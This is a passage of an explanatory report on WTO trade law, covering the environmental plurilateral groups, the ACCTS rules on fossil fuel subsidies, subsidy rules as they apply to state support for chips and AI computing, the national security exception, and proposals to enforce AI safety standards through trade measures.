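The broadest group, the Trade and Environmental Sustainability Structured Discussions, began in November 2020. By March 2026 it had 79 participants, just under half of the WTO's members. India has not joined it or the other two groups. A week before the Yaoundé conference, participants published a package of documents on their first five years of work, according to the WTO's *Participants launch MC14 environmental sustainability package, chart new phase of action* (2026). They said they were ready to choose priorities and "deliver concrete actions".

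The Dialogue on Plastics Pollution also dates from November 2020. Six years later its participants were looking into single-use plastics and access to waste-management technology, as the WTO's *Director-General* (2026) reports.

New Zealand convenes the third group, the Fossil Fuel Subsidy Reform Initiative, which began in December 2021. Chobanova (2024), in *Addressing harmful subsidies*, a set of WTO slides, counts 48 co-sponsors. China, India and the United States are not among them. At the 2024 conference in Abu Dhabi, the co-sponsors issued an updated statement, a work programme and a list of sample questions for Trade Policy Reviews, the sessions in which WTO members examine one another's policies. The questions may be the most practical thing any of the groups has produced, because a government can put them to any member under review, including one that has not joined the initiative.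 The member under review does not have to change its policies in response.

Similar work goes on in other coalitions. A group of trade ministers concerned with climate change met in Yaoundé and adopted a "menu of voluntary actions", mostly further dialogue, according to Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026). IISD (2025) reports that members of a separate coalition on fossil fuel subsidies have promised to publish inventories of their subsidies.

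All this has changed what trade officials discuss. Asmelash (2022), in *The Regulation of Environmentally Harmful Fossil Fuel Subsidies*, describes how fossil fuel subsidies, "notably absent" from earlier work on trade and the environment, became prominent. Tariff or subsidy cuts that governments made because of the groups are much harder to find. In its *Agreement on Climate Change, Trade and Sustainability (ACCTS) Overview*, New Zealand's foreign ministry cites an OECD estimate that governments spent 1.1 trillion dollars supporting fossil fuels in 2023. That total is a poor measure of the groups' effect, because it moves with energy prices and some of the biggest economies never joined the initiative. But political support also seems to be weakening, since the G20's 2025 declaration did not repeat its earlier commitment to reform these subsidies.

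### The four-country agreement

Costa Rica, Fiji, Iceland, New Zealand and Norway launched talks on the Agreement on Climate Change, Trade and Sustainability (ACCTS) in September 2019, and Switzerland joined them a few months later. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Timeline and history of ACCTS* shows that neither Fiji nor Norway signed the resulting agreement.

The parties will abolish tariffs on more than 300 environmental goods. *Vernehmlassungsantwort* (2026), a submission from the Schweizerischer Gewerbeverband, Switzerland's small-business federation, gives the Swiss count as 360. The list includes solar panels, turbines and electric vehicles, as well as wool, wood products and recycled paper. New Zealand exports wool and wood, and its foreign ministry presents better market access for both as a benefit of the deal. Wool is renewable, but sheep emit methane.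 The negotiators got past the old dispute over how to define environmental goods partly by accepting one another's preferred products, which is easier with four governments than with 18.

The ministers of the four countries describe the agreement as fully consistent with WTO rules. If so, each party presumably has to extend its tariff cuts to all WTO members under the MFN rule, since 360 products are far too few for the agreement to qualify as a free-trade area. Yet the agreement has no critical-mass threshold. The parties can afford to let outsiders benefit because they lose very little tariff revenue. New Zealand expects to lose 1.6 million New Zealand dollars a year, according to *Agreement on Climate Change, Trade and Sustainability*, a set of cabinet papers from its foreign ministry.

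The agreement also covers services, which the Environmental Goods Agreement talks left out. The parties list 110 environmental and related services (114 by the Swiss count), such as engineering, architecture and advice on sustainable farming and forestry. Each party sets out its own commitments in a schedule, so a foreign engineering firm knows what access it can rely on.

The voluntary guidelines on ecolabels are meant to help designers of labelling schemes avoid creating trade barriers by accident. The Swiss federation worries that large buyers will come to demand labels that are officially voluntary, and that small firms lack the staff and money to obtain them. The guidelines can do little about this because they are not binding.

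### Which fossil fuel subsidies the agreement bans

New Zealand calls the agreement's definition of a fossil fuel subsidy the first in an international agreement. The definition starts from the SCM Agreement's list of financial contributions and covers support that lowers the cost of producing or using fossil fuels or raises producers' revenues. Support for production must "primarily" target that activity, but support for consumption need only make fuel cheaper.

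The definition of a subsidy has no specificity test, so it includes a diesel tax exemption open to every industry, which the 2022 Agreement does not cover.

The rules are in the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Chapter 4 Fossil Fuel Subsidies* and the short *Annex IX List of Prohibited Fossil Fuel Subsidies*. Suppose country F joins and has, or wants to introduce, six kinds of support.

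| Support in country F | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Grant to a coal mine | Banned, even if it is decades old |
| Public money that lowers the cost of drilling for gas | Banned, even if it is decades old |
| Tax deduction for the same drilling | Allowed, but F must report it |
| Existing diesel tax refund for farmers | Allowed if F lists it, but F may not raise it or extend it to others |
| New diesel tax refund for hauliers, 5 million dollars a year | Banned |
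| Heating-fuel vouchers for poor households | Allowed under an exception, but F must report them |

The hauliers' refund fails because a party's new subsidies may not total more than one million special drawing rights a year, which is less than two million dollars. Special drawing rights are the International Monetary Fund's unit of account.

The exemption in the third row is the largest gap. The agreement bars a government from giving a gas company 50 million dollars for drilling but lets it cut the company's taxes by the same amount. The parties must review this exemption, but for now an oil producer such as Norway could join without giving up tax breaks for its drillers.

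A party can also choose a different test for support that makes fuel cheaper to use. It promises to keep the net price that its taxes and other policies put on carbon dioxide from fossil fuels above a certain level. Suppose F promises 60 dollars a tonne, and its diesel taxes amount to 150. A refund of 70 dollars leaves a price of 80, so the agreement does not treat the refund as a subsidy. A refund of 110 leaves 40, and the 20-dollar shortfall counts as a subsidy.

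This test is fair to countries with high fuel taxes. Without it, they could be banned from giving a small refund, while a country with no fuel tax would break no rule. The test's weak point is that a party can promise a level without the others' approval if it does so when it ratifies, although the level must be consistent with its climate targets.

The exceptions cover eight goals:

- closing down fossil fuel facilities
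- cutting emissions or other pollution from fossil fuels
- helping poor, remote or vulnerable communities
- keeping emergency fuel stocks
- relief after disasters and economic crises
- energy for schools, hospitals and emergency services
- securing the electricity supply for a limited time during the move to renewable energy
- biologically sustainable fishing, within limits

A subsidy must "contribute significantly" to one of these goals, a stricter test than the management exemption in the draft fishing rules. But the goals are broad enough that many governments could justify cheaper petrol as temporary crisis relief after a sudden rise in oil prices. The fishing exception is narrower because, in a developed country, the subsidised fishing may account for no more than 0.05% of the world's marine catch and 0.5% of the country's fossil fuel use.

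The chapter also does not apply to free permits in emissions trading schemes, or to fossil-based products that are not energy sources, such as plastics. Parties may keep subsidies that existing treaties on aviation and other subjects require, and may leave ship fuel untaxed until a binding international instrument makes taxing it possible.

Parties must report their subsidies within six months of the agreement taking effect for them, and update the reports every two years. They must include the exempt tax breaks, identify the law and the recipients, and give the amount per unit where they can. A joint commission of the four parties examines the reports, and with so few parties a missing report would be easy to notice.

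New Zealand's own plans are an early test of the rules. The campaign group Lawyers for Climate Action concludes in *NZ is likely breaching its free trade agreements over fossil fuel subsidies* that two measures are inconsistent with the ACCTS: a NZ$200 million fund to invest in gas fields, and planned support for a liquefied natural gas facility. The group says they also breach New Zealand's trade deal with the United Kingdom, which is already in force.

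The argument about the gas fields looks strong, because the ACCTS bans support for exploration and extraction, and a public investment is not a tax break. The argument about the gas facility is less clear, since New Zealand could invoke the exception for electricity supply. The government had not made final decisions when the group published its report. Still, New Zealand planned the measures even though it leads the WTO group on these subsidies, helped lead the ACCTS talks and ratified the agreement in 2025. The treaty did give campaigners a legal standard for challenging their government, which is more useful for that purpose than a voluntary statement.

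The Swiss government says the country already meets every obligation in the agreement, so its effect there would be to stop future governments from introducing new subsidies. The small-business federation objects to that limit.

### One ratification short

The ACCTS enters into force on the first day of the third month after three signatories have ratified it. New Zealand ratified it on 1 July 2025, and Iceland had done so by March 2026, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Joint Ministerial Statement* (2026).

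Switzerland appears closest to becoming the third country to ratify. Its government asked parliament for approval in February 2025, and the lower house agreed that autumn. A committee of the upper house then requested a public consultation, which opened in April 2026. On 9 September the government reported broad support for ratifying, according to a notice reproduced in Ziegler's *Suisse* (2026). In Costa Rica, a legislative committee recommended approval in the Asamblea Legislativa's *Dictamen afirmativo de mayoría* (2026), but the full assembly still has to vote. If either country completed ratification in December 2026, the agreement would take effect on 1 March 2027.

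The Agreement on Climate Change, Trade and Sustainability has no new members because its four parties will admit others only once it is in force. Any WTO member may then apply. The parties decide by consensus, and each must also approve the terms under its own law. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Joint Ministerial Declaration on the Agreement on Climate Change, Trade and Sustainability* (2025) adds that applicants need a record of keeping their trade and climate commitments. These conditions protect the agreement's standards, but they give each party a veto over new members. Fiji and Norway may qualify for a faster process because they took part in the talks.

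### Why India can keep an agreement out of WTO law

The four countries did not need the consent of other WTO members, but the governments behind the Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement do, because they want to add it to Annex 4, the WTO's list of plurilateral agreements. Seventy members began work on it in December 2017 and finished the text in November 2023, according to IISD's *The World Trade Organization Investment Facilitation Agreement* (2026). By the Yaoundé conference, it had 129 participants. Kanth (2026) reports in *Trade* that Türkiye and South Africa withdrew their objections, but India blocked the request on 28 March 2026.

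The agreement would make rules for foreign investors more transparent and simplify administrative procedures. Sauvant and Aggarwal (2026), in *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation*, call it modest by design. It would not open markets, protect investments or let investors sue governments.

India objects to having investment rules in the WTO at all. According to Outlook Business' *India Opposes China-led Investment Pact in WTO* (2026), its commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, said that adding the agreement "risks eroding the functional limits of the WTO" and undermining its founding principles. Third World Network notes that attempts to add investment to WTO rules have failed since the Cancún conference of 2003, and describes the agreement's supporters as a "brute majority". An Indian policy paper, *Investment Facilitation for Development at WTO*, adds that even procedural duties turn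 domestic regulation into an international commitment.

Supporters can easily answer the last point, since the agreement would bind only its parties and India could stay out and regulate as it likes. Sauvant and Aggarwal count 94 developing countries among the 131 members that backed it by June 2026. The worry about precedent is harder to dismiss. If members add one such agreement, the next group will expect the same, and a poor country that wants foreign investment may find it hard to stay out. India is also within its rights to object, since the treaty requires consensus.

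India's motives may be less principled than its arguments. The Lowy Institute's *What is India's game at the WTO?* (2026) suggests that India wants to counter a rival and gain leverage in other disputes. If so, supporters will get further by offering India concessions on other issues than by revising the text. Junio (2026), in *MC14 in Yaoundé*, writes that 165 of 166 members were reportedly in favour, but 36 of those had not joined the agreement. Some of them may have been content to let India object.

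The Information Technology Agreement avoided this problem because its participants wrote their promises into their own tariff schedules.

| Where the commitments are | Example | Who can stop the deal | Who can bring a WTO case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' own schedules | Information Technology Agreement | In practice, only a main trader | Any WTO member |
| Annex 4 | Investment facilitation, if added | Any WTO member | The parties |
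| A separate treaty | ACCTS | Its own signatories | Nobody, under the treaty's own rules |

The ACCTS parties could write their zero tariffs into their WTO schedules, and other members would welcome the cuts. But a general ban on fossil fuel subsidies does not fit into a list of tariff rates, because it needs its own definition, exceptions and reporting rules. To make the ban WTO law, the parties would have to add it to Annex 4 or negotiate a new agreement among all members, and a single oil exporter could block either.

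### Whether small groups lead to larger agreements

The ACCTS ministers call their treaty a "pathfinder" for the whole WTO. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations argues more generally that new kinds of rules tend to come from small groups and that larger groups can then learn from them. Some evidence supports this. APEC workshop slides describe how earlier APEC work informed the ACCTS chapter on subsidies, and the Information Technology Agreement grew from 29 participants in 1996 to 84, counting each EU country separately.

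The opposing fear is that coalitions will replace common rules. Junio warns that as progress moves to groups of willing members, businesses face more fragmented rules and higher costs. The concern is real for digital trade, where a moratorium on duties covering all members lapsed in March 2026 and a deal among 66 of them only partly replaced it. It applies less to the environmental groups, because the WTO had no working negotiations on their subjects for them to displace.

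Whether the ACCTS can grow is still unclear. Two of its six negotiating countries dropped out before the signing. The Information Technology Agreement began with governments that already accounted for most of the trade in the products it covered, and later members gained cheaper parts for their own industries. By contrast, the four small economies that started the ACCTS had little to give up. If its tariff cuts extend to everyone, a large subsidiser would gain little new market access by joining and would have to end support that its own industries want to keep.

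## WTO subsidy rules and state support for chips and AI computing

The fishing agreement and the ACCTS target subsidies because they damage fish stocks or the climate. Governments have written no such rules for state support of chips and AI computing. That support falls under the general SCM Agreement, which protects other countries' firms from subsidised competition.

### How the rules treat an ordinary industrial subsidy

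The WTO's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* bans outright any subsidy that depends on exporting or on using domestic instead of imported goods. A government may give any other specific subsidy unless another member shows that it causes "adverse effects". These are injury to an industry in the complaining country, the loss of a benefit that a tariff promise should have brought, or "serious prejudice", which mostly means lost sales or lower prices for a like product.

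Suppose country G gives a memory-chip maker 2 billion dollars. If G pays only on condition that the company buys domestic machines, the WTO's ban on such subsidies applies and nobody has to prove harm. Without that condition, country H must show that its own chipmaker lost business because of G's money rather than a better chip. H can win even if G's company only kept its market share, as long as that share would have fallen without the subsidy. This is hard to prove because chip prices and products change so fast.

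| | Banned subsidy | Other specific subsidy | Countervailing duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the complaining country must show | The condition on exports or domestic goods | Adverse effects | Injury to its own industry from subsidised imports |
| Who decides first | A WTO panel | A WTO panel | The importing government |
| Remedy | Withdrawal without delay | Withdrawal, or removal of the harm | An extra import duty, no larger than the subsidy |

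An importing country can impose a countervailing duty without waiting for the WTO, though the exporter's government may challenge it there afterwards. If G's aid is worth 2 dollars on a 10-dollar chip, H may add a duty of up to 20%. The duty protects only H's own market, so G's company can still undercut H's company everywhere else. A country that imports all its chips has no chip industry for the subsidy to injure, and it probably welcomes the lower price.

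### Harm to rivals and harm to the world

A subsidy that greatly increased the supply of AI chips would hurt rival chipmakers and help everyone who buys chips. Under the SCM Agreement, only the rivals' losses count. The extra computing might also use too much electricity or advance AI faster than anyone can make it safe. Those harms would fall on the whole world, but they are not adverse effects under the agreement. If the subsidised company has no foreign competitor, there is no like product to harm, however large the subsidy.

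The opposite complaint is that the rules condemn subsidies that do good. When a panel ruled in January 2026 against tax credits in the US Inflation Reduction Act, Public Citizen's *WTO Ruling Against Biden-Era Clean Energy Policies Undermines Climate Action* called the rules "not fit for purpose" in a climate crisis. But the panel ruled only against a bonus for using American materials, and the basic clean energy credit did not require them. Congress might not have passed the basic credit without the bonus, but the rules contain no exception for domestic political needs.

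### American grants, the tax credit and Intel

The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provides 52.7 billion dollars for semiconductors, including 39 billion to support production. *Chip Security* (Kim, 2025) reports that direct funding generally covers 5 to 15% of a project's cost, and that grants, loans and loan guarantees together may cover at most 35%. *Revival of Industrial Policy*, by the law professor Yong-Shik Lee (2025), lists awards that include 7.9 billion dollars for Intel, 6.6 billion for Taiwan's TSMC and 4.7 billion for South Korea's Samsung.

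Chipmakers can also claim a tax credit for building and equipping plants. It began at 25% of the cost, and in 2025 Congress raised it to 35% for plants that enter service from 2026. Kim cites an official forecast that the credit would cost 25 billion dollars. But by 2024 companies had announced about 447 billion dollars of investment, and 25% of that is about 112 billion. Some of the spending doesn't qualify, and companies don't build everything they announce, but the credit could well be worth more than the grants.

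Grants and tax credits both count as financial contributions. Both are also specific, because the grants go to the chip industry and the law limits the credit to plants whose main purpose is making chips or chipmaking machines.

Harm is harder to establish. Lee argues that Samsung and TSMC would probably not have built in the United States without the subsidies, because production there costs up to 40% more. If a plant would cost 10 billion dollars in Asia and 14 billion in the United States, a 35% credit would cut the American cost to 9.1 billion, making the United States the cheaper site. But the complaining country would still have to show that its firms lost sales or had to cut prices. Lee also relies on a provision of the SCM Agreement that presumed serious prejudice when subsidies exceeded 5% of a product's value, but that presumption lapsed at the end of 1999.

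South Korea and Taiwan, which have the biggest rival industries, also have an awkward reason not to complain, because the subsidies they would be challenging go partly to their own companies, Samsung and TSMC.

In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel for $8.9 billion. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* describes the deal as, in effect, converting Intel's CHIPS Act grant into shares. Under WTO subsidy rules, buying shares is a financial contribution, and a purchase from one company counts as specific. Global Trade Alert's *Government acquires 9.9% Intel stake to support domestic semiconductor manufacturing* classes the purchase as a subsidy to a single firm.

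Whether Intel received a benefit is less clear. A benefit exists only if the company got better terms than the market would have offered. Kent Clark Center's *Government as Owner* reports that the government paid $20.47 a share, a discount to the market price, mostly with money it had already awarded. A private investor would have accepted that price, so the share purchase may not have given Intel a benefit.

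A complaining country could answer that Intel could not have sold so many shares at once without a steep fall in the price, and that the deal loosened the conditions on the money. According to LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism*, Intel had been due to receive 5.7 billion dollars of that money over time, subject to performance milestones. The test concerns the terms at the time of the purchase, so it proves little that the stake was worth about 16 billion dollars within weeks. The conversion may have made Intel's support easier to defend at the WTO than the grants it replaced.

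### Chip funds in China and Europe

China launched the third phase of its national chip fund in May 2024 with 47.5 billion dollars. Lee puts China's total chip funding at 143 billion dollars and cites an American industry association that also found cheap loans, tax breaks, reduced utility rates and free or discounted land. Each of these can be a financial contribution under WTO subsidy rules, and the fund pays only chip companies.

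Lee treats any payout from the fund as a subsidy. But as with the Intel deal, an investment is not a subsidy if a private investor would have accepted the same terms, because it then confers no benefit. A government challenging an investment would need to know those terms, and members' subsidy reports are often late or incomplete. It might have an easier case against a Chinese plan from 2022 that reportedly required recipients to buy chipmaking equipment from Chinese firms. If the plan did require this, it falls under the outright ban.

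The 43 billion euros usually cited for the EU Chips Act in comparisons includes private investment, as Kim notes, but Lee compares it with Chinese and American public money as if it were all subsidy. Much of the public money comes from national governments, whose aid the European Commission must approve. In November 2025, for example, it approved a Czech grant of 450 million euros for an Onsemi plant making silicon carbide power chips, according to Global Trade Alert's *EUR 450 million in state aid for Onsemi's new semiconductor manufacturing facility*. The grant is a specific subsidy, and a rival power-chip maker might well lose sales to the new plant, but the United States has little reason to object because Onsemi is American.

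### Vouchers, power and land for AI computing

Some Chinese cities give AI companies computing vouchers, which pay part of the bill for renting processors in a data centre. If a start-up owes 10 million yuan and the city pays 3 million, the city has made a financial contribution and the start-up has received a benefit. The voucher is specific if only AI companies can get one.

Whether WTO subsidy rules cover cheap electricity depends on who supplies it and who qualifies for it. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours. If a state-owned utility charges it 20 dollars less per megawatt-hour than the market price, the discount is worth about 17.5 million dollars a year. That discount is a financial contribution, as is cheap public land. If the utility is private, the complaining country must prove that the government directed it to offer the discount. A discount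 for data centres alone is specific, but one for every customer above a certain size might not be, unless data centres were almost the only customers to receive it.

| Support | Financial contribution and benefit | Specific | Harm that another member could prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act grants and credit | Yes | Yes | Possible, once the new plants take sales from rivals |
| US stake in Intel | Contribution yes, benefit arguable | Yes | Possible, but hard to separate from Intel's other aid |
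| China's chip funds | Depends on the terms of each investment | Yes | Possible, and unnecessary if recipients must buy Chinese machines |
| EU countries' chip grants | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Computing vouchers | Yes | If only AI companies qualify | Very unlikely, because computing is a service |
| Cheap power or land for data centres | Yes, if below the market price | If only data centres qualify | Very unlikely, for the same reason |

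### The gap for cloud computing

The last two rows fail because the SCM Agreement covers trade in goods. A data centre sells computing time, which is a service, and serious prejudice under the agreement depends on the effects on competing products. A foreign cloud company that loses customers to a subsidised one cannot point to a like product. Countervailing duties don't help either, because cloud computing doesn't pass through customs.

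The WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) contains no equivalent rules. In Article XV, members recognise that subsidies can distort trade in services and promise to negotiate rules on them. Three decades later, they have not agreed on any. A member that thinks another's subsidy has hurt it may ask for consultations, and the other must give the request "sympathetic consideration".

The GATS offers foreign suppliers some protection against discrimination. If a member has promised to treat foreign computing companies no worse than its own, subsidizing only domestic ones may break that promise. But many governments excluded subsidies from these promises, and a subsidy open to foreign companies that build locally would not discriminate.

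The ban on local-content subsidies can still apply to support for a data centre because of the equipment the centre uses. If a city offers cheap power only to centres that run domestic chips, the subsidy depends on using domestic over imported goods. The centre's output is a service, but the chips are goods, so a foreign chipmaker's government could bring a case without proving any harm. If the city offered the same discount without that condition, the foreign government could not challenge it under the SCM Agreement. A government can therefore support AI computing almost without limit as long as it leaves the choice of chips to the operator.

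### Disputes over chips

The chip industry has seen one major round of countervailing duties. After memory prices collapsed in 2001, banks rescued the South Korean chipmaker Hynix with new loans and debt relief. In 2003 the United States and the EU decided that the Korean government was behind the rescue and imposed duties of about 44% and 35%, respectively. Japan imposed a 27% duty in 2006.

South Korea challenged all three duties at the WTO, largely over whether its government had directed private banks to lend. In 2005 the Appellate Body overturned a panel's finding against the United States because the panel had judged the pieces of evidence separately rather than together. Japan lost in part and later cut its duty. The Hynix cases show that importers can respond to hidden support for a chipmaker, but those cases required domestic memory producers, a slump and years of investigation and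 litigation.

A discriminatory tax was much easier to remove. In March 2004 the United States complained that China charged 17% value-added tax on chips but refunded most of it on those made at home. China agreed to end the refund that July, before a panel had even begun work. (Lee dates the settlement to 2007, the year of a different agreement on Chinese tax refunds.)

In December 2022 China brought a WTO case against American controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The complaint rests on trade rules other than the subsidy rules, because export controls are not subsidies. The United States replied that the WTO cannot review matters of national security. Kim reports that the case was still in confidential consultations two years later.

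China's case against the Inflation Reduction Act went further. To earn the Act's bonus credits, a project had to use entirely American steel and iron and source a set share of its manufactured components, rising from 40% to 55%, in the United States. Naidu points out that the United States did not dispute that these requirements broke WTO rules. It argued only that they protected public morals against unfair competition from China.

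The panel rejected the defence. Officials and senators had promoted the law as economic rather than moral policy. Projects that used foreign steel still got the basic credit, and the steel rule shut out allies as well as China. The panel also accepted that America's own interventions, including the CHIPS Act and orders pursuing "dominance" in AI, cast doubt on any broad moral objection to state support. That reasoning would make chip subsidies hard to defend on the same ground.

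The panel ruled only on the law's domestic-content bonuses, which cost much less than the hundreds of billions of dollars Naidu gives as the value of the condemned programme. Those estimates cover all the law's energy credits. The panel recommended that the US withdraw the bonuses by 1 October 2026, according to ARY News' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies*. The date had no legal force because the US appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members. USTR said the report underscored its doubts about whether the WTO can regulate trade in a world of "severe and sustained trade imbalances".

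Nobody had challenged a major chip subsidy programme at the WTO by April 2025, according to Lee, who suggests that every big chipmaking country fears a complaint against its own programme. The nearest thing to a new case is China's objection to the EU's proposed Industrial Accelerator Act. The European Commission proposed the act in March 2026, and it would tie some public support to products made in the EU. China told a WTO committee in April that this would break the rules on local content, and the Commission replied that it had designed the law to respect the EU's commitments.

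### The national security exception

A government whose subsidies break WTO rules can try to defend them under Article XXI of the GATT. The article allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to trade in arms or in other goods for supplying a military establishment, or is taken during a "war or other emergency in international relations".

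Members avoided testing this exception for decades. Since 2019, panels have ruled that they can check whether one of the three situations exists, but they have left governments wide freedom to define their security interests. Kim's survey of the rulings shows that panels have described an emergency in different ways.

| Ruling | Action | What counts as an emergency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2019 | Blocking transit of Ukrainian goods | Armed or latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability | Emergency found, and the action justified |
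| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | Not prosecuting a pirate broadcaster during a break with Qatar | An exceptional and serious crisis between states | Emergency found, but too remote from the action |
| United States, 2022 | Tariffs on steel and aluminium | A situation comparable to war in its effect on international relations | No emergency |
| United States, 2022 | Labelling Hong Kong's goods as Chinese | A breakdown or near-breakdown in relations | No emergency |

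Only the Russian ruling became binding. Saudi Arabia and the United States appealed the others to the Appellate Body, which could no longer hear appeals, and Saudi Arabia's dispute was later settled.

The United States says that each member judges for itself whether the exception applies. It reads the words "which it considers necessary" as governing the whole provision, including the three situations. It repeated the argument in the Inflation Reduction Act case to defend a rule that denied an electric-car credit if certain Chinese companies were in the supply chain. USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* (2025) describes protecting essential security as every member's right and responsibility. China dropped its claim against this rule after Congress ended the credit, so the panel did not decide it.

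Kim concludes that the CHIPS Act would fail the panels' test as long as the United States and China are not in armed conflict and maintain trade and diplomatic relations. That is probably right under the 2022 rulings but less certain under the 2019 ruling, in which the panel accepted "latent armed conflict" and heightened tension. Kim thinks relations over Taiwan may already amount to that. Michigan Public (2025) observes that the government bought a stake in Intel when there was no war or acute economic crisis, because of competition with China and the race for AI. A panel would probably treat both reasons as political and economic differences.

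The strongest American objection is that a chip plant takes years to build, so a government that waited for a war before subsidising one would get its chips too late. But if every government could decide for itself that a distant risk was enough, the exception would cover almost any industry. The situation concerning military supplies might suit chips better, since modern weapons depend on them, but Kim found no panel ruling on it, and most subsidised chips go to civilian customers.

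Article XXI, the GATT's security exception, may not apply to the subsidy rules, because it begins "Nothing in this Agreement", which refers to the GATT. Lee notes that most lawyers think the GATT's general exceptions, such as the one for health, cannot excuse a breach of the SCM Agreement, and the same doubt applies to the security exception.

The United States wants members to adopt a binding interpretation that would stop panels from reviewing security claims. Naidu stresses that adoption needs only three-fourths of the members, or 125, and fears that the interpretation would free powerful countries from the rules. Adoption seems unlikely, because WTO members almost never vote and most of them would gain little from giving larger countries this freedom.

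### How far the rules restrain the race

Governments worldwide had spent or pledged about 380 billion dollars for chips by May 2024, according to Kim. The SCM Agreement doesn't limit this total, and its clearest effect is on the conditions governments attach to their support. The American tax credit depends on where a company builds its plant, not on whose machines it installs, so it falls outside the banned category. The Inflation Reduction Act and the EU's proposal suggest that the largest economies have become less worried about violating even the outright ban.

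The procedures are also slow compared with building a chip plant. The agreement gives a panel 90 days to report on a banned subsidy, but the Inflation Reduction Act panel took over a year. By the time a case against a chip grant ended, the plant might already be running, and it would stay where it was even if the government had to withdraw the subsidy.

Governments that object to foreign chip subsidies increasingly act outside these procedures. The Biden administration doubled its tariff on Chinese chips to 50%. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reports that in September 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said a broader chip tariff would exempt companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States. Such an exemption would reward domestic production much as a subsidy does, but without government spending. Law360's *US, 14 Allies Pledge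 Coordination On EV, Chip Overproduction* reports that the following month the United States and 14 trading partners pledged to address excess manufacturing capacity.

The existing rules could matter more if the boom ends. While demand for AI chips exceeds what factories can supply, few chipmakers lose sales to subsidised rivals, so a complaining country has little harm to prove. If governments pay for too many plants and prices collapse, importers with their own chip industries could impose countervailing duties, as they did against Hynix. Those duties would tax surplus chips at the border only after governments had paid for the capacity to make them, and would not apply to subsidised computing that customers buy over the internet.

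## Whether the trading system could host AI safety rules

The WTO's subsidy rules protect competing firms, so a government cannot use them to object when another government funds dangerous AI. Members would need a new rule to do that, and hardly anyone has proposed one. The closest published plan would use trade restrictions to enforce safety standards written by a separate organisation. Most other work on AI and trade law is about how to stop national AI rules from obstructing commerce.

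### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose laws meet its minimum standards and whose regulators can enforce them. National regulators would inspect AI companies, which should ease governments' fear of losing technical secrets to foreign inspectors. Small countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

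Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. The model comes from aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other governments meet international safety standards and can bar the airlines of those that do not.

In the strictest version, a country must write these trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Governments often fail to punish treaty violations because each hopes another will bear the cost. Under this version, the penalties would apply by default, and governments would have to act together to avoid them. Trager and colleagues concede that this version would take more political will to start, and that if a key market left, others might follow.

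Trager and colleagues cite a study that found treaties with a trade component much more likely to achieve their aims, though governments may attach trade penalties mainly to goals they already share. They also point out that aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold, but better aircraft would have prevented many accidents under any treaty.

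AI is also harder to stop at a border than an aircraft. If a carmaker designs its brakes with a model trained in an uncertified country, a customs officer cannot see this in the finished car, just as an officer cannot tell from imported steel whether the mill ran on coal. Trager and colleagues mention new standards for tracing digital goods, but these would work only if every supplier in the chain used them honestly.

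### What trade officials and lawyers have in mind

*Trading with Intelligence* (2025), the WTO secretariat's first comprehensive study of AI, is mainly about growth. It projects that AI could add almost 14 percentage points to trade growth by 2040 if all regions adopt it, and about half that if adoption is uneven. It discusses safety as part of "trustworthy" AI, and the main risk it identifies is that countries will regulate AI in conflicting ways. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* has a similar focus. According to a summary from WITA, a trade association in Washington, the report's central message is that AI can spread the gains from trade widely if governments invest in the right policies and keep their digital rules compatible.

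Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, comes closer to the question of safety rules. Other international bodies have mostly issued voluntary principles on AI, whereas the WTO has binding rules, a dispute system and 166 members. Azevedo nevertheless advises against negotiating new rules, because members lack the political will and decide by consensus. Azevedo recommends first finding out how much the existing Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) can do. Azevedo (2025) applies the same approach to the EU's AI Act.

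### Safety tests as technical barriers

The TBT Agreement covers mandatory product rules, voluntary standards and the procedures for checking that products comply. If a government drafts a rule that affects trade and departs from international standards, it must notify the other members and let them comment. A member that is still dissatisfied can raise a "specific trade concern" in the TBT Committee.

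*Trading with Intelligence* counts more than 160 notifications that members have submitted through this system about rules on cybersecurity, connected devices and robots, and reports that members had begun to submit notifications specifically about AI. No member had yet brought a formal dispute over AI. The committee lets governments question one another's AI rules before they take effect, which makes it the closest thing the WTO has to a working forum on AI regulation.

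The same agreement can also obstruct safety rules. Suppose country J bans household robots unless the AI model inside has passed J's safety test, and country K's robots fail. K could complain that J discriminates against foreign robots, or that the test restricts trade more than J's goal requires. The agreement lists safety, national security and the prevention of deception as legitimate aims, so J's goal would probably be acceptable and the dispute would be about the test.

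Trager and colleagues expect trade restrictions on AI to face a "necessity test" that WTO judges developed in disputes over Korean beef and American gambling laws. A panel would weigh four things:

- how important the protected interest is
- how much the measure contributes to protecting it
- how far the measure restricts trade
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available

They think AI controls based on agreed international standards would probably be allowed under WTO rules, as long as the controls reduce risk effectively. That condition could be hard to meet for the most serious risks, because a country can produce accident statistics for robots that injure people but not for a disaster that has never happened.

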